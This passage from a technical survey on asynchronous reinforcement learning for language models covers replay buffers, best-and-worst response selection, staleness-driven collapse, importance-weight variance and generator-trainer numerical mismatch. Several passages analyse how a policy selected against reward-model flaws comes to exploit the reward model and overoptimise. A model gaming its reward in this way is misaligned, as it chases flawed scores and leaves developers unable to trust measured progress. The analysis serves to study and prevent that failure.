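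The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. One successful configuration had five generators and three trainers, while the baseline without a buffer had six generators and two trainers. If the baseline was balanced, $\mu$ was 3, so the new split used each response an average of 1.8 times and needed 44% less generation compute per update. The summary reports savings in generation compute of up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. With the buffer, it made sense to move a GPU from generation to training, the opposite of the rebalancing in the table above.

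The buffer also kept the model's answers more varied, and accuracy improved most when the model had several attempts at a problem. However, a policy can give varied answers and still drift far from the reference, and the optimal-reuse formula doesn't account for drift.

### Reuse only when fresh samples run short

In other experiments, results depended on the buffer's design. When ReFlow's developers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition maths and reused a fixed share of the previous step's samples, learning slowed and final performance fell. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) also describes naive replay as poorly suited to language models, whose policies change quickly with each update. Its buffer discards responses that are too old. Each batch keeps all its fresh responses and adds individual stored ones whose rewards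 differed most from their group's average. This method beat both GRPO and naive replay on maths at three model sizes.

ReFlow instead lets the share of reused samples vary. When the generators are late, the trainer can fill the batch from the buffer, but at most half of the batch may be repeats. Each repeat counts half as much in the loss as a new sample, so repeats can supply at most a third of the update. The buffer holds only samples from the latest two versions of the policy. *ExGRPO* (2025), which replays earlier successful answers and retires problems the model has learned to solve, worked best when half of the batch was replayed.

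When training an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, ReFlow's trainer was idle 15.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for an asynchronous system without replay. Its developers report up to 2.06 times the throughput of existing systems, but they count every token the trainer processes, including repeats. If half of each batch were repeats, throughput could double without any increase in fresh tokens. Their plots of reward against time are better evidence, and show the 8-billion-parameter maths model and a 4-billion-parameter coding agent reaching rewards comparable to the baselines' in less time. That gain reflects the combined effect of replay, better scheduling and a changing split of GPUs.

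The paper also gives a theoretical reason to include some repeats. Suppose the gradient from fresh samples has variance $v_F$, and the gradient from repeats has variance $v_R$ and a bias of size $\Delta$. The combined error is smallest when repeats get a share

$$\frac{v_F}{v_F + v_R + \Delta^2}$$

of the weight, up to their share of the batch. If all three terms are equal, that share is a third. The argument covers a single update, however. It leaves out that the repeated samples have already moved the policy once, random errors included, which is how repetition could add drift even when each update looks well estimated.

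At the extreme, a run could train entirely on stored samples. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, reran the original algorithm on archived responses from finished runs, and training generally collapsed. Training the model to imitate the archived responses worked much better, and the responses from the last few steps were often enough to recover the final model's performance. Old samples therefore keep much of their value, but a policy-gradient loss can be the wrong way to use them.

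### OAPL: a loss with a finite target

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replace the policy gradient with a regression. Their method, OAPL, starts from the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. For every response, that policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)} = r(x,y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

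OAPL estimates $V$ from a group of responses and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the first equation. It needs no importance weights. Unlike online DPO, it has a finite target for each response, so repeated updates would eventually stop.

The experiments use $\beta = 1$ to estimate $V$ and 0.001 in the regression, which puts that target very far away. If four of eight answers are correct, $V$ is 0.62, so the target log-ratio is $0.38/0.001 = 380$ for a correct answer and −620 for a wrong one. A few passes over the data are unlikely to get near either value, so the finite target alone probably doesn't explain why training was stable.

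Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition maths, sending new weights to the generator every 50 updates. On three benchmarks, it outperformed GRPO with a lag of at most one update. Training stayed stable when they doubled the interval to 100 updates.

The coding experiment reused samples more explicitly. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter model for one pass over its own stored responses, about 400 updates. They then generated eight new responses to each of 4,000 prompts and made four training passes over them. The resulting model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, which others had trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO. It used about 200,000 generated samples, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter samples are counted as half.

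Reuse can explain only part of this saving. The second round accounts for about 32,000 of the 200,000 samples, and the run used the rest at most once. Ritter and colleagues also reported the best of the four checkpoints from that round, which slightly favours their model.

### What reuse costs in drift

OAPL's KL term penalises movement away from the behaviour policy, but that policy changes at every synchronisation, so the trained model can still move a long way from its starting point over a run. Ritter and colleagues left out a penalty towards the original model because they wanted only to maximise reward. ReFlow's results also concern reward and speed. For maths and code with checkable answers, reward and speed may be all a team needs to know about. With a learned reward model, these results don't show whether the faster run has just overoptimised sooner.

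The closest test on preferences is *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, whose small model matched synchronous online DPO on TL;DR despite using a replay buffer. Its loss can lower the probability of a response that has become too likely, much as the 73% label does in the DPO example. The extra drift that Noukhovitch and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from DPO treating labels as certain. But most of the GPUs in the trajectory balance run were generating, so it had far more fresh responses to choose from than a run that repeats each mini-batch while waiting for new ones.

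## What can idle generation GPUs do when training is the bottleneck?

In the 2.8-billion-parameter TL;DR run, the generation GPU was idle half the time because training took twice as long as generation. Noukhovitch and colleagues used that time to sample more responses to each prompt and trained only on the two that differed most in reward.

### The best and worst of four

This experiment raised $K$, the number of responses per prompt, from the usual 2 to 4. The reward model scored all four, and the trainer used only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Generation took twice as long, which just filled the idle time, while the trainer still processed one pair per prompt.

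The reward gap within a pair roughly doubled, and the policies learned much faster, so Noukhovitch and colleagues halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. At all three model sizes, the policy reached the same win rate as before in just over half the time, which made training 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous run. But at every size the policy drifted further to reach that win rate. The difference shrank as the models grew but was still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

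With twice as many responses per update and half as many updates, the run generated as many responses as before. It trained on only half of them.

Scoring two more responses per prompt adds about a fifth to the trainer's work, by the operation count used earlier, if the training GPUs do the scoring and the reward model is as large as the policy. Noukhovitch and colleagues, however, found no significant increase in step time.

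### Splitting the factor of 2.5

The total speed-up is roughly 2.5 times. The asynchronous setup gives a factor of about 1.25, measured against a synchronous run with slow generation software, and halving the number of updates gives a factor of 2. A synchronous run could also halve its updates, but it would have to wait for the extra responses to be generated.

The table gives the estimated total time for each arrangement. One unit is the time the generation GPU needs to produce two responses per prompt. Training on three GPUs takes two units per update. The estimates assume that four responses take twice as long to generate as two, and ignore the extra scoring and other overhead.

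| Arrangement | $K=2$, 256 updates | $K=4$, 128 updates | Speed-up from $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split placement, in turn | 768 | 512 | 1.5 |
| Split placement, overlapped | 512 | 256 | 2.0 |
| Ideal shared placement | 448 | 256 | 1.75 |

At $K = 4$, the overlapped run has no idle time left, so it ties with ideal shared placement. At $K = 8$, generation would take four units per update and become the bottleneck, so the run would have to reach its target in 64 updates to break even.

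The idle GPU could instead take over some of the scoring. In the same units, the best division of that work would shorten an overlapped step from 2 to 1.75, which saves much less time than halving the number of updates.

In practice, generating more responses doesn't always take proportionally longer. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani et al., 2025) measured generation with a 3-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs and found that the time per token fell 21-fold as the number of responses per GPU rose from 8 to 512, then levelled off. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small reasoning model, also notes that generating more responses in parallel may barely increase the time a batch takes. A run with such spare capacity could use a larger $K$ than the table suggests.

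Sampling four responses may account for only part of the factor of 2. Noukhovitch and colleagues don't report a run with two responses per prompt and half as many updates, so if the original run was longer than necessary, some of the saving came simply from shortening it.

### Why a wider gap speeds up learning

If the scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst is 1.13 standard deviations for two responses and 2.06 for four. The ratio is 1.8, close to the doubling in the experiment.

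The width of the gap has no direct effect on the online DPO loss, which uses only the ranking. One indirect benefit of a wider gap is that the labels become more reliable. Under the reward model's training assumption, a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$. If one standard deviation equals one unit of reward, a pair with the average gap gives these figures:

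| $K$ | Average gap | Labeller agrees | Agreements minus disagreements, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 75.6% | 51 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 88.7% | 77 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 94.5% | 89 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 97.2% | 94 |

Pairs on which the labeller disagrees push the policy the wrong way and cancel some of the progress from the other pairs. Going from two responses to four doubles the generation work and raises the net figure by half. Going from four to eight doubles the work again but raises the net figure by only 15%.

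Choosing the best and worst of four summaries of a post also makes the difference in score within each pair 1.8 times as large. Differences unrelated to quality, such as word order, stay about the same size, so a greater share of each update goes towards whatever the reward model measures.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that DPO learns little from pairs of responses with similar rewards. They sampled 400 responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, picked one pair per prompt at chosen points in the reward distribution, and ran offline DPO. When the better response was two standard deviations above the mean reward and the worse one was two below, the trained model won 50.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, after correction for length. The win rate fell to 35.2% when the worse response was instead one standard deviation above the mean.

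When correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, extra responses to a problem raise the chance of having a right answer to compare with a wrong one. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, two responses include both a right and a wrong answer 48% of the time. The chance rises to 84% with four responses and 98% with eight.

The GSM8K runs used this method from the start. Online DPO trained on the best and worst of four answers, while RLOO trained on all four, and both runs generated the same number of answers. The synchronous runs took 385 minutes with RLOO and 218 with DPO. DPO was also more accurate and drifted slightly further, but the losses differ, so the extra drift may not come from the selection. In preliminary tests, RLOO did worse when it trained only on the best and worst answers.

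### When more samples make the model worse

Raising $K$ has diminishing returns, and Xiao and colleagues found that performance eventually falls, so even a team with plenty of spare generation has reason to limit $K$. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst responses from samples of different sizes and measured the length-corrected win rate.

| Responses per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
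| Before DPO | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Most of the gain came from increasing the number of responses from 2 to 5, which supports the choice of $K = 4$. Increasing it from 5 to 20 added less than two points.

The worst responses seem to cause the decline. With 400 responses per prompt, replacing the worst response with one about two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%. Xiao and colleagues recommend a simple version of this, which pairs the best of all the responses with the worst of five random ones. With this method, performance rose steadily up to 200 responses for three of the four models tested and slipped slightly after 100 for the fourth.

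They suggest that extreme pairs lead to overfitting, and the training loss was indeed lowest on those pairs. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They claim that the DPO loss saturates, leaving little to learn, because the reward gap grows with the number of responses. But the gap inside the DPO loss comes from the policy's own log-ratios, which are all zero at the start of training, whatever scores the reward model gave.

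The TL;DR experiment was probably far from having this problem, so its extra drift probably has another cause. The worst of four responses is on average only 1.03 standard deviations below the mean. The worst of five, which Xiao and colleagues recommend, is further below it.

### Why the drift might increase

Training towards the best of several responses moves the policy further than training towards a typical one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, gives a known limit on this distance. The KL divergence between the distribution of the best of $K$ responses and the policy that generated them is at most

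$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

This limit on KL divergence is 0.19 for two responses, 0.64 for four and 1.20 for eight. Going from two to four raises the limit 3.3-fold, while the best response's average lead over the mean reward grows 1.8-fold. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, and $1.8^2$ is about 3.3, so the reward gain grows in proportion to the distance. Selecting from more responses allows larger steps, but this calculation gives no reason to expect more drift at the same reward.

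Errors in the reward model could explain why it did. If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, they would make up the same share of the gap at every $K$. But rare, large errors would affect more prompts as $K$ grows. If 1% of summaries had a flaw that made the reward model score them above all others, at least one such summary would appear for 2.0% of prompts with two responses, 3.9% with four, 7.7% with eight and 47% with 64. For each of those prompts, the trainer would treat a flawed summary as the best.

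The policy then produces the flaw more often, so the next batch contains more of it. The DPO loss makes this worse because it keeps widening the margin on a pair even when the label is wrong. Some of the policy's movement goes into exploiting the reward model, which adds drift without raising the win rate as judged by the gold model.

This explanation fits the trend with model size. In these runs the reward model was as large as the policy, and Noukhovitch and colleagues had found separately that larger reward models let a policy reach the same win rate with less drift. The policies grew too, so the trend doesn't prove the explanation. Training one size of policy with reward models of several sizes would separate the two effects.

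Generating more responses than the trainer uses doesn't always increase drift. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* also samples more responses to each prompt than it uses in an update, partly because independent samples can be duplicates. Its small model still drifted no further than online DPO with two responses, but its method uses a different loss and doesn't train only on the extremes.

### West-of-N

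Noukhovitch and colleagues took the idea from *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), which used it to train reward models. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". Pace and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each new prompt, used a preference model trained on human labels to pick the best and worst, and added the pair to the training data for a new reward model.

On TL;DR, a reward model trained on half of the human labels matched human preferences on 70.9% of held-out pairs. Adding the best-and-worst pairs raised this to 72.5%. Adding pairs from prompts with only two responses, labelled by the same preference model, instead lowered it to 70.2%, because many of those pairs were close in quality and had unreliable labels. GPT-4's judgements confirmed that the labels became more accurate with more responses.

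Pace and colleagues also considered the risk of selecting the preference model's mistakes, but saw no sign of it with up to 64 responses. They prove that if the preference model's probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then with enough responses the best-and-worst pair has the right label with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. The guarantee requires this accuracy on every possible pair, so it doesn't apply if the model has even one exploitable flaw.

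Their result is only partly reassuring for online DPO. The new reward model learned from equal amounts of human and generated data, and in the main experiments the responses came from a fixed policy. In an online run, the policy moves towards the selected responses and then generates the next set, so a mistake can reinforce itself.

### Selecting responses for GRPO

Methods from 2025 and 2026 apply similar selection to reasoning tasks, where GRPO usually trains on many responses per prompt. Xu and colleagues generate $n$ responses and train on the $m$ whose rewards have the largest variance. They prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, so sorting by reward finds it quickly. If $m = 2$, the subset is the best and worst responses, as in the TL;DR experiment. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so those two responses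 would get advantages of $+1$ and $-1$ however far apart their rewards were.

Selecting from a larger group of responses changes the mix of correct and wrong answers used for training. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time. Among 64 answers, about six are correct, and a trainer that keeps 16 can use all six with ten wrong ones. If the model generated only 16 answers, 19% of groups would contain no correct answer.

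Xu and colleagues tested the method on maths and chemistry questions with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. It reached 99% of ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast. On a single GPU, the method generated 32 or 64 responses per prompt and trained on a quarter of them, while ordinary GRPO generated 8 or 16 and trained on all of them. On eight GPUs, both methods generated 512 responses, but Xu and colleagues' method trained on only 128 and was 1.7 times as fast.

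The gain came partly from updates that needed less compute and partly from selecting by variance, which gave higher accuracy than keeping the same number of responses at random or keeping only the highest-scoring ones. In a test on one GPU, generating about 64 responses worked best. Beyond 128 the results got worse, partly because the GPU's memory filled up and generation slowed. Xu and colleagues recommend generating two to four times as many responses as the trainer uses.

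All these runs were synchronous. They had spare capacity because generation could handle far more responses at once than training could fit in memory, not because one group of GPUs was waiting for another to finish. Some newer runs are training-bound in a stronger sense. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that policy updates could take three to five times as much computation as generation when a model learns to call tools. They adopted the same selection rule to reduce the computation spent on updates.

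Other methods also train on fewer responses, but not all of them generate extra ones:

| Method | What it does | Speed-up over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| *CPPO* (2025) | drops 87.5% of responses, keeping those with the largest advantages | 3.51 |
| *Learn from the Gap* (2026) | drops responses before computing their log-probabilities | 2.9 |
| *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) | drops responses and prompts, then reweights the rest | 1.61–1.64 |

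These figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In a direct comparison on geometry problems, *Learn from the Gap* reports 159 seconds per step for its own method, 336 for CPPO and 454 for GRPO. Its method and GRPO reached similar peak accuracy.

The reweighting in the last row of the table addresses a bias caused by selection. A batch of extreme responses doesn't represent what the policy usually produces, so the average gradient changes even if every response is fresh. Importance weights can correct this, and with them accuracy stayed within 0.37 percentage points of ordinary GRPO. Xu and colleagues make no such correction, and warn that their method behaves like off-policy training. In an asynchronous run, this bias would add to the bias from older samples.

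A generator can also produce responses to more prompts than training will use. *RISED* (2026) generates a group of responses for each of twice as many prompts as it needs, then trains on half of the groups. *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) uses a small model to generate extra responses with less compute, then trains both that model and a larger one on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of them. For the larger model, those responses are off-policy from the start.

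The work on reasoning provides little evidence about drift. Xu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in five of their six configurations, and they report accuracy instead of divergence from the starting model. Their rewards came from rules that check the answer and its format, which leave fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model does. They also caution that results may differ for open-ended dialogue. Even for reasoning, the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these methods have no shared benchmark and that nobody has compared how their gains grow with the number of extra responses.

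Selection after generation makes sense only while the generation GPUs would otherwise be idle. If generation becomes the bottleneck during a run, for example because responses get longer, the extra samples start to delay training. The system can then lower $K$ or select among answers before they are finished. *Prune as You Generate* (2026) trains a small addition to the model to predict the quality of unfinished answers, and stops some of them early so that the remaining group has a more even mix of right and wrong answers.

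## How much staleness can a run bear before it fails?

Most of the evidence on outright failure comes from GRPO on problems with checkable answers. In these runs, the reward rises for a while and then drops abruptly. Experiments on preferences have produced fewer such failures. However, CoPG's win rate fell to zero at $N = 16$, and DPO on chat became too unstable to use when the generator received new weights only every 100 updates.

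Some of the findings should carry over to preference losses. Whatever the reward, the distance between a policy and its samples depends on the number and size of the updates between them. Extreme importance weights can add noise to any loss that uses them, including PPO and Proximal RLOO. Online DPO has no such weights, which may partly explain why it tolerates older samples. A KL penalty may also stabilize a preference run, if the software computes it correctly on old samples.

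The exact thresholds probably don't carry over. Failure may also be harder to notice, because a learned reward model can keep giving higher scores to a policy that is getting worse.

### Staleness times learning rate

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition maths problems. They used ordinary GRPO, with no extra correction for old samples. The generator received new weights every $S$ updates, with $S$ set to 8, 16 or 32, so samples were on average 3.5, 7.5 or 15.5 updates old. They tested each interval with four values of the learning rate $\eta$, which scales every update.

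The table shows the update at which each run collapsed. The results were the same for both model sizes.

| | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S = 8$ | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| $S = 16$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| $S = 32$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run was stable when the product of the interval $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$ was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less, and every run collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore halves the highest safe learning rate.

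Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate:

$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 10^{-6}$, for example, collapse came at update 32 for all three intervals.

The agreement is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues date a collapse by the first set of transferred weights that performs badly. At $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the model could have failed at any point in the first 32 updates. Runs with shorter intervals narrow the range, and if one constant applies to all the runs, it lies between about $2.9\times10^{-5}$ and $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Most settings had only one run, but three runs of the 3B model at each learning rate with $S = 32$ gave identical collapse times.

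A small change in learning rate can determine whether a run collapses. With $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-7}$, the product $S\eta$ is $3.2\times10^{-6}$, and the 3B model collapsed at update 320. Lowering $\eta$ to $8\times10^{-8}$ reduces the product to $2.56\times10^{-6}$. The formula predicts a collapse at update 400 for this setting, but the model trained for about 1,400 updates without one. Runs at three lower learning rates were also stable for that long.

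The constants depend on the model and the training setup. Qwen3-8B, trained on a different set of maths problems with $S = 16$, collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320 for the three higher learning rates, twice as late as the Llama formula predicts. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, it was stable for about 800 updates.

These results also fit the finding that a lag of one update does little harm. If average staleness is what matters, as Song and colleagues' theory assumes, the Llama models could tolerate a constant lag of one at a learning rate of about $1.2\times10^{-6}$, six times the highest stable rate tested at $S = 8$. This is an extrapolation, since Song and colleagues didn't test a constant lag of one.

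### Why a failing run can look stable

Part of the theory is a bound on the error that old samples introduce. Let $\theta$ be the current weights and $\phi$ the generator's weights, $k$ updates older. If $U$ is the largest step the optimiser can take at a learning rate of 1, the two sets of weights differ by at most $kU\eta$. If the average gradient also changes smoothly with the generator's weights, then for some constant $C$,

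$$\|\text{stale gradient} - \text{fresh gradient}\| \;\leq\; C\,\|\theta - \phi\| \;\leq\; C\,U\,k\,\eta.$$

The lag $k$ grows from 0 to $S-1$ and returns to 0 when the generator receives new weights, so the bound follows a sawtooth. Its average is proportional to $(S-1)\eta/2$, so it increases with both the interval $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$.

The bound limits the size of the error but not its direction. Errors in random directions partly cancel, but errors that keep pushing the policy the way it has just moved can accumulate. Song and colleagues model this as a feedback loop with a threshold above which the updates align. Their optimiser, AdamW, adjusts for the size of the gradient, so the policy then moves a roughly constant distance $v\eta$ per update. If the loss stops being reliable at a distance $R$ from the starting point, the policy gets there after $R/(v\eta)$ updates, regardless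 of $S$.

Below the threshold, the remaining movement is mostly random, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of updates. Reaching the same distance then takes a number of updates proportional to $1/\eta^2$, and the run may finish long before that.

The model assumes that the errors reinforce one another from one interval to the next, which the bound doesn't prove. The model also can't fully explain the fastest collapse. At $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the policy had failed by the first weight transfer, so feedback between intervals could not have contributed.

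Lowering the learning rate can therefore prevent a collapse or only delay it. Suppose a run with $S = 32$ collapses at update 32, and the team cuts the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. The new setting would appear to solve the problem in a trial of 250 updates, but a longer run might still collapse. Unstable runs of the 3B model could improve on both training and validation problems at first, so rising scores don't rule out a later collapse.

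Song and colleagues also tracked the *gradient cosine*, which measures how closely successive gradients point in the same direction. It stayed high in the runs that failed quickly. In runs near the stability boundary, it fell to the level of a stable run and rose only around the time of the collapse, so it gave little warning. They recommend a coarse sweep of $S$ and $\eta$, followed by a test over the full intended length of training.

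### How importance weights become heavy-tailed

Importance weights can correct the error from old samples. But a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so it becomes less reliable as samples get older or responses get longer.

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01 after one update. If the policy keeps moving in the same direction, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the lag $k$. The average weight of a whole response stays at 1, but the average squared weight is $e^{0.1k^2}$.

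| Lag | Median weight | Weight exceeded by 1 response in 740 | Fresh responses that a batch of 512 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 463 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 5.5 | 343 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 20 | 103 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 81 | about 1 |

At a lag of 8, the weights are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most responses count for almost nothing and a few count for a great deal. Staleness would do less damage if the policy moved in random directions. The average squared weight at a lag of $k$ would then be $e^{0.1k}$, and the batch would still be equivalent to about 230 fresh responses at a lag of 8.

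The last column is the *effective sample size*, which for a batch with weights $w_i$ is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If one of eight responses has a weight of 9 and the other seven each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is $16^2/88 \approx 2.9$.

Huang and colleagues tracked the effective sample size while training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with a lag of up to 10 updates. They capped each response's weight at 8, which delayed collapse longer than the other clipping and masking methods they tried. The effective sample size still fell, then the policy moved rapidly away from the generator and accuracy dropped.

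They conclude that noisy gradients drive the collapse. The order of events fits that explanation, but the effective sample size also falls whenever the current policy moves away from its samples, so the drop may be an early symptom of the problem instead of the cause.

### VCPO

Huang and colleagues' method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), keeps the cap on the weights and makes two further changes. First, it lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls:

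$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS}/B}{(\text{ESS}/B)_{\text{fresh}}}}.$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, and the denominator comes from a step on fresh samples. If the effective sample size is normally 90% of the batch and falls to 22.5%, the learning rate halves. The calculation uses the uncapped weights because capping them could mask a drop in effective sample size.

The second change replaces the group-average baseline with one that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

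$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of a response and $g_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose two responses have gradients of equal size, rewards of 1 and 0, and weights of 4 and 1. The usual baseline of 0.5 multiplies their gradients by 2 and −0.5. The new baseline is 0.94, which changes these factors to 0.24 and −0.94, so the heavily weighted response no longer dominates. Computing the gradient sizes adds 19% to the time of a training step.

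The table compares VCPO with synchronous training. The first two tasks used a 7-billion-parameter model. The third was competition maths with tool calls and responses of up to 12,000 tokens.

| Task | Lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
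| AIME 2025 | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The headline 2.5x speed-up comes from the last task, where VCPO took 220 steps and the synchronous run took 300. Each VCPO step was also 1.8 times faster. Huang and colleagues chose a shorter lag for this task because of its long responses and tool calls. Even at a lag of 2, a run that only capped the weights collapsed.

In a stress test, VCPO stayed stable at lags up to 128 and matched synchronous accuracy. Lags above 10 had no practical benefit, because the speed gains had already levelled off. Huang and colleagues tested only dense models, in which every token uses all the weights, and left mixture-of-experts models to future work.

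VCPO's success doesn't prove that noise causes the collapse. Lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of a noisy gradient, but it also keeps the policy closer to the one that generated its samples. Song and colleagues' results suggest that this second effect is enough to prevent some collapses.

### Staleness and numerical mismatch

A numerical mismatch between generation and training software can make a run fail in a similar way even when its samples aren't stale. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, warn that this mismatch compounds in tasks with many turns.

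*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects by splitting each token's importance weight:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{trainer, now}}}{\pi_{\text{generator, then}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer, now}}}{\pi_{\text{trainer, then}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer, then}}}{\pi_{\text{generator, then}}}.$$

The first factor measures how far the policy has moved, and the second measures how much the generator and trainer disagree. Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer would have given it 0.48 with the same weights, and the updated policy gives it 0.60. The factors are 1.25 and 0.96, and their product is 1.20. Calculating them separately shows whether a run needs fresher samples or better-matched software.

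Numerical mismatch between the generator and trainer can be serious on its own. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a run reported by Fireworks in which GLM-5.2 collapsed around step 20, after clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens. When the generator and trainer produced identical probabilities, clipping discarded no tokens and the run remained stable.

*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes this mismatch from asynchronous training. Its method, REINFORCE Zero, makes the generation and training programs agree exactly whenever their weights agree, then corrects for staleness with ordinary importance weights on each token, without clipping them or rejecting samples. Training remained stable for 20,000 updates. The method used lags of 2 and 8 on maths and also learned at a lag of 64 on tool use. Its throughput was 2.40 times that of synchronous training with the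 same matched software.

This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that weights become unusable at a lag of 10. One likely reason is that they weighted whole responses, whereas REINFORCE Zero weights each token separately. In the 1,000-token example, the weight of a whole response is useless at a lag of 8, but a single token's weight has a standard deviation of only 0.08. Separate weights don't compound across tokens, but they leave some bias because they don't correct for how often the earlier part of the response would occur under the current policy. Another reason, according to Shen and colleagues, is that staleness changes the weights smoothly, while numerical mismatch makes them fluctuate in ways that importance weights don't fix.

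Matching the software reduced generation throughput by 8.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That loss is small compared with the possible gain from overlap, and an AI agent now does the matching for each new model.

### Score Centering

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) accepts the mismatch between generator and trainer and changes the policy update instead. It starts with the case where every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average policy gradient is then zero with fresh samples, but not when the generator's policy differs from the trainer's.

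Let $q$ be the generator's probabilities for the next token, $p$ the trainer's, and $s = \nabla\log p$ the *score*, the direction that makes a token more likely. The average update at that position is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \text{Cov}_q(R, s).$$

Only the second term depends on which tokens led to better rewards. The first pulls the trainer towards the generator whenever the expected reward is positive, whether or not the generator's choices were good. Marek and Ryabinin call this first term "drift", which is separate from KL drift. The generator then receives the trainer's new weights, and its numerical error shifts them again, so the pull can accumulate over many updates.

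In the two-response example, the generator's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the current policy's are 0.8 and 0.2, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The pull towards the generator contributes −0.12 to the push on the first response, and the useful term contributes 0.24. *Score centering* subtracts the average score, which removes the pull and leaves 0.24. The correct value is 0.16, so the useful term still needs an importance weight.

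Subtracting the group's average reward would also give 0.24, because the example has only one decision. In a longer response, the expected reward changes from token to token, so a single average can't remove the pull at every token.

Marek and Ryabinin's experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown show why it helps to separate the two kinds of mismatch. In some runs, the generator used 8-bit numbers, which made its probabilities less accurate. PPO collapsed in these runs, while score centering worked well on its own. In other runs, the generator received new weights only every 64 updates. PPO did not collapse there, and the best results came from combining score centering with capped or masked importance weights.

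They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model with an inaccurate generator. In the most severe case, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, capped importance weights reached 12%, and every other method finished below 5%. The mismatch was deliberately extreme and the responses were short, so the experiment is only a proxy for long training with smaller errors. In a milder test, capped importance weights did nearly as well as score centering, with 51% against 52%. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposed the same capped weights as a remedy for numerical mismatch.

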